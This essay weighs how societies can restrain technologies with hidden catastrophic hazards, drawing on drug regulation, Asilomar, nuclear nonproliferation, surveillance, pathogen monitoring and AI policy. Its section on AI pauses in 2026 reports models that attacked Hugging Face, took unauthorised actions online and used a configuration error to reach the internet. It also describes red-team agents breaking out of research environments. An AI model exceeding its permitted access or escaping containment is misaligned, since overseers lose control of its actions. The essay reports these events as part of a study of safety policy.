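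Delaying a new medicine can do much more harm, but it can also prevent harm. Doctors in Britain could prescribe propranolol, a heart drug, from the mid-1960s, but American regulators did not approve it for angina until 1973. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, each year of delay means 10,000 more deaths. Yet the same agency kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, wanted better evidence that it was safe. Elsewhere, the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies.

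Drug regulators have a reason to wait too long, since the victims of a bad drug are usually easier to identify than the people who die waiting for a good one. But drugs are a limited guide to catastrophe, because a harmful drug injures the people who take it and doctors can stop prescribing it. Withdrawing a product may come too late if the harm spreads by itself or cannot be reversed.

The break-even comparison can also cover delay. Suppose a technology would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, but has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whose harm would be 1,000 times the total benefit. That harm equals 50,000 years of benefit, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.002 percentage points. A year of research would do this if it had more than a 2 per cent chance of finding the hazard in time for people to avoid it.

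That is a low threshold, but many studies would not meet it. If a technology's worst possible catastrophe would do only ten times as much harm as the technology does good, the same research would need a better than even chance of success even if the risk were as high as 0.4 per cent.

### The version that survives

A general rule against technologies that might carry hidden hazards is indefensible, because it would have blocked vaccines and electricity, whose dangers were either small or worth accepting. A rule calling for restraint only when harm could spread widely and last, the benefits are modest or available in a safer way, and a delay has a reasonable chance of revealing the danger is much harder to refute.

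The same reasoning would not have blocked Jenner's vaccine, because smallpox was killing people every year and harm from the vaccine would mostly have appeared first in those who received it. It would not have blocked the early railways either, since their accidents were local and soon obvious. By 1900 there was a case for studying what coal smoke was doing to the climate. That research would have cost almost nothing compared with the railways, and it would not have required anyone to stop building them.

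CFCs are the difficult case. They could spread everywhere, and their main benefit was a safer refrigerator, so the conditional rule would have recommended research before mass production. But in 1928 that research would probably have found no danger. Limiting how much manufacturers could sell would still have reduced the damage, but it would have left more households with ammonia refrigerators.

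## How far restraint can work before a danger is known

People can change or abandon a new technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in England, described this obstacle to restraint in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The makers of CFCs could have dropped them at little cost in 1930. By 1974, when chemists published a warning about them, CFCs were in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and governments took another 13 years to agree on a treaty limiting them.

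In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist argued that it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, because people would know more later and could meanwhile spend the money on something else. This is a reasonable argument about when to do research, but a weaker one about when to impose controls, because a technology keeps spreading while people wait. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and its investors now stand to gain or lose money depending on how soon it can sell its next model.

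### Scientists who stopped themselves

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have added DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

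As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they thought more dangerous. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976. It began relaxing them within three years, as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared.

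The pause was unusually easy to keep because it lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and most of those depended on public grants. No company was yet selling anything made this way. Berg warned in 2008 that scientists should reach such agreements early, before companies dominate a field. The organisers left biological weapons off the meeting's agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up a secret programme to make such weapons with genetic engineering.

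The pause by Berg and his colleagues guarded against a danger they already suspected. The use of weakened bacteria also gave some protection against dangers they had not foreseen, because a microbe that dies outside the laboratory cannot spread, whatever harm it might do. But nobody can show that Asilomar prevented a disaster.

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for restraint at a much earlier stage, over mirror bacteria that they thought nobody could build for at least a decade. Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each such molecule. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise it, and that the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack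 it. It could then spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to try to build one, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

One of the 38, the biologist Kate Adamala, had won an American government grant in 2019 to work towards a mirror cell, but she gave up that work. *Wired* magazine had published an article about the danger in 2010, but people building cells did not examine it properly until they consulted experts in immunity and ecology. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop. Few people defend making a whole mirror cell. Mirror proteins are a harder case, because they could serve as long-lasting drugs, but a machine for producing them cheaply would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium.

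Mirror life shows the Collingridge dilemma at its mildest, because experts identified a plausible danger before anyone had a product to lose. It also shows that voluntary restraint depends on knowing about a possible danger, since biologists could agree to stop only after somebody had told them what might go wrong.

### The AI pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses at AI companies in 2026 came after something went wrong. OpenAI halted some training in the summer after its models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic did the same after its own models took unauthorised action on the internet. Both companies suspended some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took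 unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. That month, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

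OpenAI used the time to look for faults it did not know about. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired these faults and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI barred internet access while training its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

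This is a good example of a pause that uncovered hidden hazards, but OpenAI already knew where to look because of the earlier escapes. An 11-day search of the same computers would have revealed much less about a different kind of danger, such as a slow effect on the people who use the models.

Anthropic's next delay had a different cause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pre-training its next main model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company wanted a higher standard of safety before it trained anything more powerful, and Amodei said that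 no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued.

The delay was still in force in early December, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Unlike in the summer pauses, Anthropic acted before an accident, but it still had particular dangers in mind. In its filing for the share sale, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, possibly the same one, to protect the model from thieves. It also warned investors in the filing that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

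Amodei does not expect companies to restrain themselves for long and wants Congress to pass a law. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of the same article, gives more details. A company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Companies would also have to wait 14 days before using any new model for research meant to increase capabilities, though they could use it for safety work. OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved.

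Unlike most of these measures, a fixed waiting period applies whether or not anyone suspects a danger. By the earlier formula for safety research before a launch, a 90-day wait would give researchers about a 92 per cent chance of finding a hazard that takes five weeks to find on average, but only about a 5 per cent chance if the average is five years.

Competitors who agree to slow down may also be breaking the law against cartels, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Some critics suspect the companies have other motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from rivals. Reed Albergotti, a journalist at Semafor, thinks slower development would help the companies financially, because each new model costs more than the last. Both criticisms are reasons to let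 outsiders check how a company uses a delay, though neither shows that a delay would be useless.

### Fewer teams

A government can also limit who may use a technology through licences, controls on equipment or treaties. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. He also suggests licensing amateur biologists and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. When a dangerous technology first appears, only specialists may be able to use it, so these limits could allow a few years to prepare other defences.

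Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that restraint can work. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build the weapons and agreed to let inspectors check their nuclear material. Security guarantees from allies also gave many governments less reason to want a bomb.

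The scarcity of plutonium did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said a crude bomb would be simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. Another physicist later worked out such a design. The cost of explosive power is not the obstacle either, as Nielsen puts it at about $8,000 per kilotonne for one modern American bomb. But nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium, and governments control what exists. Governments would not have had this advantage if a battery and some glass had been enough to make a bomb.

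A trained AI model is a computer file that can be copied. Developers of open models publish this file for anyone to download and cannot recall it later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model delays the point at which many other people can run something similar by about four months. Theft of the file could end that delay in a day, which is why Anthropic wanted better security before training its next model.

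AI does need one scarce ingredient, specialised chips. Barnett and Scher note that developers train the most advanced models on many thousands of these chips, which governments could track and restrict, though they add that this could change. Restricting chips would limit the training of new models more than the use of existing ones, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. By contrast, a country that enriches uranium has a limited amount of material, and each bomb uses some of it up.

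Limiting the number of teams can reduce the risk from hidden hazards of execution before anyone identifies them, because fewer people will be making mistakes. In the earlier example, cutting 50 teams to 5 lowered the ten-year risk from 39.4 to 4.9 per cent. But that example assumed that everyone knew how dangerous each team was, which nobody knows when the hazard is hidden.

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk they pose by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one such person or thousands to cause devastation, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving their number therefore makes a difference only if the number required falls within a narrow range.

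The same reasoning applies to careless teams. Suppose a technology has a hidden hazard, and each team's yearly chance of setting it off could be anything from one in a billion to a certainty, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Over ten years, 50 teams would have a 33 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and 5 teams a 22 per cent chance. Removing nine-tenths of the teams would reduce the risk by only a third. The cut makes little difference if the hazard is so easy to trigger that even five teams would probably set it off, or so hard to trigger that 50 probably would not.

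Another limit of licensing is that governments have little reason to require it before they know of a hazard. They restrict plutonium because they know its dangers, but in 1930 they had no reason to license the makers of a new refrigerant that appeared safe. Requiring a licence for every new product would stop a great deal of useful work.

### Protective technologies first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Changing the order can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make a secret bomb factory smaller and harder to detect. He would encourage better ways to monitor disease outbreaks and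 find hidden weapons programmes.

Companies have too little reason to follow this advice. As Nielsen explains, safety often benefits everyone, including people who do not pay for it, so markets supply less of it than people need. One remedy would be to tax companies for the harm their products do to others, and he suggests studying a tax on dangerous AI. Such a tax would be hard to set for future harm, and impossible to set for harm that nobody has noticed.

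Some protections may be impossible to develop. Barnett and Scher doubt that investing in defences will be enough, because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

Sorting dangerous technologies from safe ones is harder still. Suppose one in 1,000 new technologies carries a catastrophic hazard, and a panel of experts flags 80 per cent of those and only 5 per cent of the safe ones. For every 1,000 technologies, the panel would flag about 51, of which fewer than one on average would be dangerous. Delaying all 51 might still be worthwhile if the catastrophe were bad enough. But a panel can do this well only when a danger leaves some clue. If a hazard is completely hidden, the panel is as likely to flag a safe technology as a dangerous one, and it would delay useful inventions without reducing the risk from the rest.

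In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok fears that a government trying to hold back dangerous technologies would also hold back their remedies, since research on vaccines and research on dangerous viruses overlap. He adds that the most responsible people are the most likely to obey a ban. For example, a ban on laser uranium enrichment would stop General Electric from making fuel for power stations, but it might not stop North Korea from making bombs.

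Tabarrok draws the bolder conclusion that people may be safer if they develop technology as fast and on as many fronts as possible. He imagines that every black ball in Bostrom's urn has at least one antidote, and that civilisation is safe if the antidote comes out before the black ball or at the same time. Drawing several balls at once makes it more likely that the two come out together.

Developing several technologies at once reduces the risk only slightly. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each a possible technology, including one black ball that causes catastrophe and one antidote to it. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out in an earlier draw than the antidote about 45 per cent of the time. People also have to build and distribute an antidote after they discover it, and a vaccine must reach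 billions of people to counter a virus that one laboratory can release.

His argument for speed is better. If a dangerous technology comes first, the world is exposed until the antidote arrives, and faster progress shortens the wait. This helps if the danger depends on time, as when a few people might attack in any given year, but not if it depends on how much people use the technology. If CFC sales and atmospheric science had both advanced twice as fast, chemists would have warned of the danger in half the time, but the same amount of gas would already have escaped.

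Nielsen once believed that society should restrict harmful products, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, but leave basic science alone. He now doubts that this rule can always work. If a discovery makes destruction trivially easy, disaster may follow directly from the science, with no product in between to ban. He has not found a replacement that would keep most of the benefits of open research, and nobody else has an obvious one.

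### Watching everyone

If a discovery made it easy for anyone to destroy a city, restricting materials or a few laboratories would not be enough. Bostrom argues that governments would have to catch every attacker before the attack, and he describes a system that could do so, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

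Policing within countries would not stop governments from attacking each other or refusing to police their own people. So Bostrom adds global governance strong enough to make every state comply when the survival of civilisation is at stake. He thinks the two together could protect the world against most of the vulnerabilities he describes.

Bostrom also considers waiting until a danger appears before building a surveillance system, but the system would take years to build, and a discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Governments could instead build it beforehand and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely, since a future government could switch it on.

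Bostrom says only that the chance of a vulnerable world is a reason in favour of such powers. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them, though critics often read him as recommending them. He lists several reasons against. A despotic government could use the system to stay in power, and people who know they are being recorded may stop expressing unpopular opinions. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If it adopted a harmful ideology, no other country would be left to show that a different way of life worked better.

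These proposals do little about hidden hazards. The panopticon would detect people doing something that almost everyone condemns, but people set off hidden hazards while doing work that everyone approves of. If Thomas Midgley had worn a tag throughout his research on CFCs, an officer watching him would have seen a chemist making refrigerators safer. Global governance is more useful once somebody suspects a danger, because it could stop other countries from going ahead when one holds back.

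The case for policing also depends on how likely small groups are to become able to cause enormous harm. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that this is already happening, because he has never seen data showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who looked for a rise in the damage done by small groups and found no strong one. This is a fair reply to the claim that the danger is visibly growing, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since nobody would have predicted the atomic bomb from a record of explosions up to 1944.

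Hanson also warns against planning around extreme cases, as lawyers warn that unusual cases lead to bad laws. A stronger government could prevent some unlikely disasters but cause others, and it is hard to weigh the two. Hanson objects that Bostrom, thinking people already know about the disasters a government could cause, says almost nothing about them in his paper. New technology might create new ways for a government to go wrong, and those deserve as much study as new ways for a terrorist to succeed.

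### When one authority is wrong

Tabarrok argues that a world government strong enough to prevent catastrophes would probably cause one. It would have to stay in power to do its job, and so would have reasons to crush opponents and hold back any invention that might strengthen them. It would also want dangerous technology for itself. Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons in case a state rebelled, and the surveillance system he describes relies on AI. Tabarrok adds that governments do not always solve problems they have the power to solve. Many states, for example, subsidise fossil fuels even though they know about the harm.

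Governments have done enormous harm. In 1958 China's leaders merged the country's collective farms into huge communes and told farmers everywhere to plant crops too close together and plough too deep. Local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. The famine that followed killed perhaps 30 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity. That is well below Bostrom's threshold, but a world government could make such an error everywhere at once, leaving no neighbouring country with a surplus to share.

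Tabarrok's argument is strongest against a permanent state that controls everything, but it does not rule out narrower measures. International inspectors already check nuclear material in most countries without governing them, and he accepts that some global governance can bring large benefits.

Barnett and Scher compare how risky AI development would be under four arrangements. In the table's last arrangement, countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Harmful lock-in means the world gets stuck with bad values or bad rulers, as in a permanent dictatorship.

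| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| One American government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour the halt, but they rate it as a medium risk for lock-in because somebody would have to enforce it. They rate the single project as a high risk because the people running it might seize power.

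They also propose an off switch, meaning the laws, inspections and equipment that would let countries stop advanced AI development together. Building it would not commit them to using it. This partly answers Collingridge, since it keeps control possible while people learn more. Like surveillance on standby, it would give great power to whoever held it, though it would monitor data centres and chips instead of everyone's daily life.

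Whether one authority is safer than many depends on how far the harm can spread. Suppose ten countries of equal size each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving a technology, and their mistakes are independent. If the harm from any one mistake would spread everywhere, the chance of a catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. A single world authority with the same error rate would reduce that chance to 1 per cent.

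If the technology ruins only the countries that approve it, two must be wrong before the harm passes 15 per cent of humanity, and the chance of that is about 0.4 per cent. The world authority would still be wrong 1 per cent of the time, and its mistake would ruin all ten countries. A world authority would therefore do the most good if it dealt only with things that can cross borders by themselves, such as gases and microbes, and left other decisions to separate countries.

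## How to limit damage from a danger nobody predicted

A fire door slows a fire whatever started it, and some defences against catastrophe work in the same way. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort defences into three layers according to when they act:

- Prevention keeps harm from starting.
- Response keeps harm that has started from growing into a global catastrophe.
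- Resilience lets people survive a global catastrophe and recover from it.

"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" is concerned with extinction, so it counts resilience as a success even if only a few people survive to rebuild. To stay below Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation, the defences together have to keep more than 85 per cent of humanity alive.

### Small trials first

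A team can limit the damage from a danger it hasn't predicted by starting on a small scale, where it can still reverse what it has done, and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. In March 2006, a London clinic gave six healthy volunteers the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes the volunteers began to fall ill, and all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The drug harmed only six people because the trial was small, and waiting a day after the first volunteer would have limited the harm to one. European regulators now advise such a wait.

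The team should decide beforehand what would make it stop, because later it will have reasons to explain a bad result away. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas was damaging the seals of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage, but managers took each safe return as evidence that it was acceptable. Since the team can't name an unforeseen harm in advance, it should agree to stop whenever a result falls outside the predicted range, even if nobody has been hurt. This rule would have halted the Castle nuclear tests after the Bravo explosion exceeded its predicted yield.

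A trial also has to be large enough to detect rare harms. In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes diarrhoea, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. The vaccine caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. A trial of that size has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such case, but infants sometimes develop the condition without the vaccine, so a few cases are weak evidence that the vaccine caused them. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in 1999, after doctors had given it to hundreds of thousands of children. Companies tested each of its two main successors on more than 60,000 infants.

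Some hazards appear only above a certain scale. London's Millennium Bridge swayed so badly under crowds in June 2000 that it closed within two days. Engineers later sent growing numbers of people across one span and found that it hardly moved until about 160 were on it, so a trial with 100 people would have missed the problem.

Small trials can also miss slow hazards. A ten-year trial of CFC refrigerators in a thousand kitchens would not have shown that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call this a latent risk, one that many people create together without knowing it, usually because the damage is indirect or delayed. Small trials work better against what they call unseen risks, which a few people can set off by doing something new. Even then, the trial has to be reversible, unlike Thomas Austin's first release of rabbits in Australia, which was small but could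 not be undone.

### Watching for anything unusual

When trials miss a hazard, noticing its effects early can still limit the damage. British scientists in Antarctica began measuring ozone in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that CFCs could harm it, so they had enough data to recognise the collapse they reported in 1985. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. People monitoring for unknown dangers therefore need to investigate readings that make no sense.

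The best-developed modern example is sewage sequencing. Health agencies usually test sewage with PCR, which looks for the genetic material of a germ chosen beforehand. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads genetic fragments from everything in a sample, so it could detect an organism nobody has seen before (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026). This would matter most with a virus like HIV, which spread for decades before doctors noticed that people were ill.

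The virus's genetic fragments are hard to find among all the others in sewage. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which fewer than 0.6 per cent of fragments could be matched to viruses, even after the laboratory had removed solids and bacterial cells. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants rather than people.

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) combined sequencing data from four studies with infection figures for 11 viruses. In a week when 1 per cent of people caught COVID-19, between one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion of the sequenced fragments came from the virus, depending on the study. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues suspect that differences between sewers and between laboratory methods explain much of this range. They then estimated the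 yearly cost of monitoring one site closely enough to collect 100 fragments of a new virus before a given share of people had caught it.

| Virus and method | Before 1% have caught it | Before 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| Like COVID-19, untargeted | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million–over $1 billion |
| Like COVID-19, enriched for known viruses | $69,100–$101,000 | $69,100–$287,000 |

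In a city of a million people, 1 per cent is 10,000 infections and 0.01 per cent is 100. If infections double every three days, an alarm at 100 infections comes about 20 days sooner than one at 10,000. For a virus like COVID-19, gaining those 20 days costs about $1.8 million a year for each site, even by the lowest estimate.

Enrichment is much cheaper because it uses probes that pick out fragments of about 40 known respiratory viruses. But this makes it partly a search for known threats, and a new virus may not match any of the probes. Norovirus, which the probes did not target, became five times less common in one set of enriched samples and 25 times more common in another.

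A detector for engineered viruses involves a similar compromise. *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing*, from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, describes software that looks for junctions where a known virus's genome abruptly changes to another sequence. The software raised 14 alerts from 35 billion pairs of genetic fragments. Thirteen were false, and the other was a harmless laboratory sequence derived from HIV. When the researchers set the software to report every junction the first time it appeared, it raised about 12,000 alerts, far too many for people to check. They estimate that weekly sequencing, at about $1.5 million a year, would catch an engineered virus that shed like COVID-19 before 0.2 per cent of people had been infected. The software cannot detect changes to a virus that is not on its list.

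Sequencing has improved quickly. In 2023, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found the untargeted method too insensitive to track variants. An American network called CASPER now uses it to track variants of COVID-19 and norovirus. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (2026) describes the network's first two years, with 27 sites covering 13 million people. SecureBio (2026), the non-profit that now runs the Observatory's work, reports that the network found measles in the sewage of more than a million people when only one person was known to have it, but that nobody has checked how many cases the network missed. Another project sequenced sewage every week for 18 months and, according to a review on PREreview, unexpectedly found H5N1 bird flu in the spring of 2024.

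These were all viruses that scientists already knew, so the method is still unproven on a new one. Even untargeted monitoring covers only some class of dangers that people have already imagined. Ordinary sequencing would certainly miss a chemical or a software fault, and it would probably miss a mirror bacterium, because the enzymes that laboratories use to copy and read DNA do not work on mirror-image DNA.

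IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to spend up to $100 million a year on a national system for detecting new pathogens. The system would include nasal swabs at 20 airports, and IFP expects these to reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015 per cent of air travellers had caught it. This estimate comes from simulations, and IFP is campaigning for the system, but the system would cost far less than a pandemic.

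### From alarm to containment

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. The Center for Health Security (2026) imagines that sewage from three large American cities contains a respiratory virus 15 per cent different from any known influenza. Doctors have not yet found anyone ill with it. Officials would have to decide whether to warn the public, test travellers or wait for another sample. The Center warns that the monitoring system could become "an expensive data generator" unless officials agree on rules and train staff beforehand.

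Delay increases the damage when harm spreads by itself. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days from sample to notification. If infections double every three and a half days, four times as many people will have caught the virus by the time the notification goes out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise governments to keep response teams always ready and to make sure the disaster cannot disable the response. For example, a plan for a power cut should not be stored only on a computer.

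People can sometimes contain a danger without understanding it. In 1918, 15 years before scientists isolated a human influenza virus, the governor of American Samoa turned away or quarantined arriving ships, and nobody there died of the influenza pandemic. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Similarly, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, whatever the reason. They did so four times in March 2020.

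Both methods rely on a boundary that somebody can close. An island already has one, but a power grid or a computer network has one only if engineers built it to split into sections. Building in these divisions costs money and makes the system less efficient in ordinary years, so operators tend to leave them out.

### Food, shelter and recovery

If containment fails, survivors will need food. Countries hold grain stocks equal to about 30 per cent of a year's use, and people directly eat only about 40 per cent of the grain the world uses. Most of the rest feeds animals or becomes fuel. If smoke or dust blocked enough sunlight to cut harvests by 80 per cent, the remaining harvest would supply half of the grain people eat. Stocks would cover the other half for about 18 months if countries shared them perfectly, which they probably would not.

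After that, people would need food that does not depend on normal harvests. Researchers have suggested seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. These would help whether the cause was a volcano, a nuclear war or something nobody had thought of. But factories take time to build, so governments would need to test designs and plan conversions before the disaster.

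Refuges that kept a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe might prevent human extinction, but they would not protect people outside them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a proposal for isolated underground shelters with their own supplies and permanent crews, who could survive a pandemic that travellers carried everywhere else. They also cite the objection that shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing bunkers already provide some of this protection.

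*No Place to Hide* (2026) compares how well places would withstand seven kinds of disaster, from nuclear war to solar storms. None is safe from all seven. Australia does well against the most, though it would still depend on trade. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems each help against several of the seven, so they would probably also help against a disaster nobody predicted. But these traits can conflict. A country that cuts itself off may escape a pandemic and then run short of medicines or spare parts.

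*Extinction of the human species* (2025) makes a broader case for preparing against known threats, arguing that a civilisation that has learned to handle pandemics and avoid nuclear war would also be better at noticing an unfamiliar danger and coordinating against it. This is plausible, although some skills do not transfer. For example, a good vaccine programme would not have helped anyone understand ozone depletion.

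### When every layer fails together

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the value of layers in a formula. The chance that a hazard causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

A hazard gets through only if prevention fails, response then fails too, and resilience fails after both. If the chance of failure at each stage is one in ten, one hazard in 1,000 gets through. Halving any of the three chances halves the overall risk, so money should go wherever a halving is cheapest. For example, little can be done to contain the damage once a large asteroid has struck, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. With a large enough budget, the cheapest improvements in one layer run out and it becomes worth strengthening all three.

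Prevention is usually the hardest layer to improve against a hidden hazard, because nobody knows what to prevent. That is a reason to spend more on the other two layers than one would against a known danger.

In the example, the layers failed independently. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of hazards get through all three layers because of a common cause, and that each layer still fails one time in ten, independently, against the rest. About 1.1 per cent of hazards now get through, eleven times as many as before. The formula still holds, because g and e are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have failed, but both are now higher than one in ten. About half the hazards that get past prevention and response belong to the common-cause group, so resilience fails against 55 per cent of the hazards that reach it.

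This makes reducing common causes of failure more worthwhile than making each layer more reliable. Halving the share of hazards with a common cause would lower the total from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent, while halving every layer's ordinary failure rate would lower it only to about 1 per cent.

A long power failure could disable several defences at once by stopping sequencing machines, hospitals and refrigerated food stores. One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In 1977 a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands forced planes to divert to a smaller airport on Tenerife. The parked planes blocked the taxiway, so departing planes had to taxi along the runway, where two collided in fog, killing 583 people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give this example, though they leave such interactions out of their advice on budgets.

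### Resilience or restriction in AI

The value of these later layers is part of a dispute over AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. They reject non-proliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), one of their four groups of measures would help however AI develops.

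*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) answers critics by arguing that non-proliferation depends on a single barrier. One breakthrough that made models cheap to train could destroy that barrier and leave a society that had relied on it with few other defences. To maintain the barrier, governments would need ever more power over what people may build and publish. Resilience relies on multiple defences, many of which work whether or not the attacker used AI.

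Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began spreading through the internet, governments did not restrict computers. Companies improved their software, repaired flaws faster and paid people who reported them. Automatic tools have long been better at finding flaws than unaided experts, and anyone can download them. Yet these tools have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

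They concentrate on misuse, and some of their remedies work only against known dangers. Companies that make DNA, for example, can screen orders for dangerous sequences only if somebody has recognised that those sequences are dangerous. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they are answering, objects that AI also brings risks its own developers don't know about. General measures such as backups and spare capacity address his objection better than screening does.

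A more serious objection is that harm may arrive faster than defences. If AI speeds up invention tenfold, institutions may not speed up as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that institutions take years to learn by trial and error, and that many keep to fixed schedules. In 2020, an American committee met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after its maker had announced the trial results, though people were dying every day.

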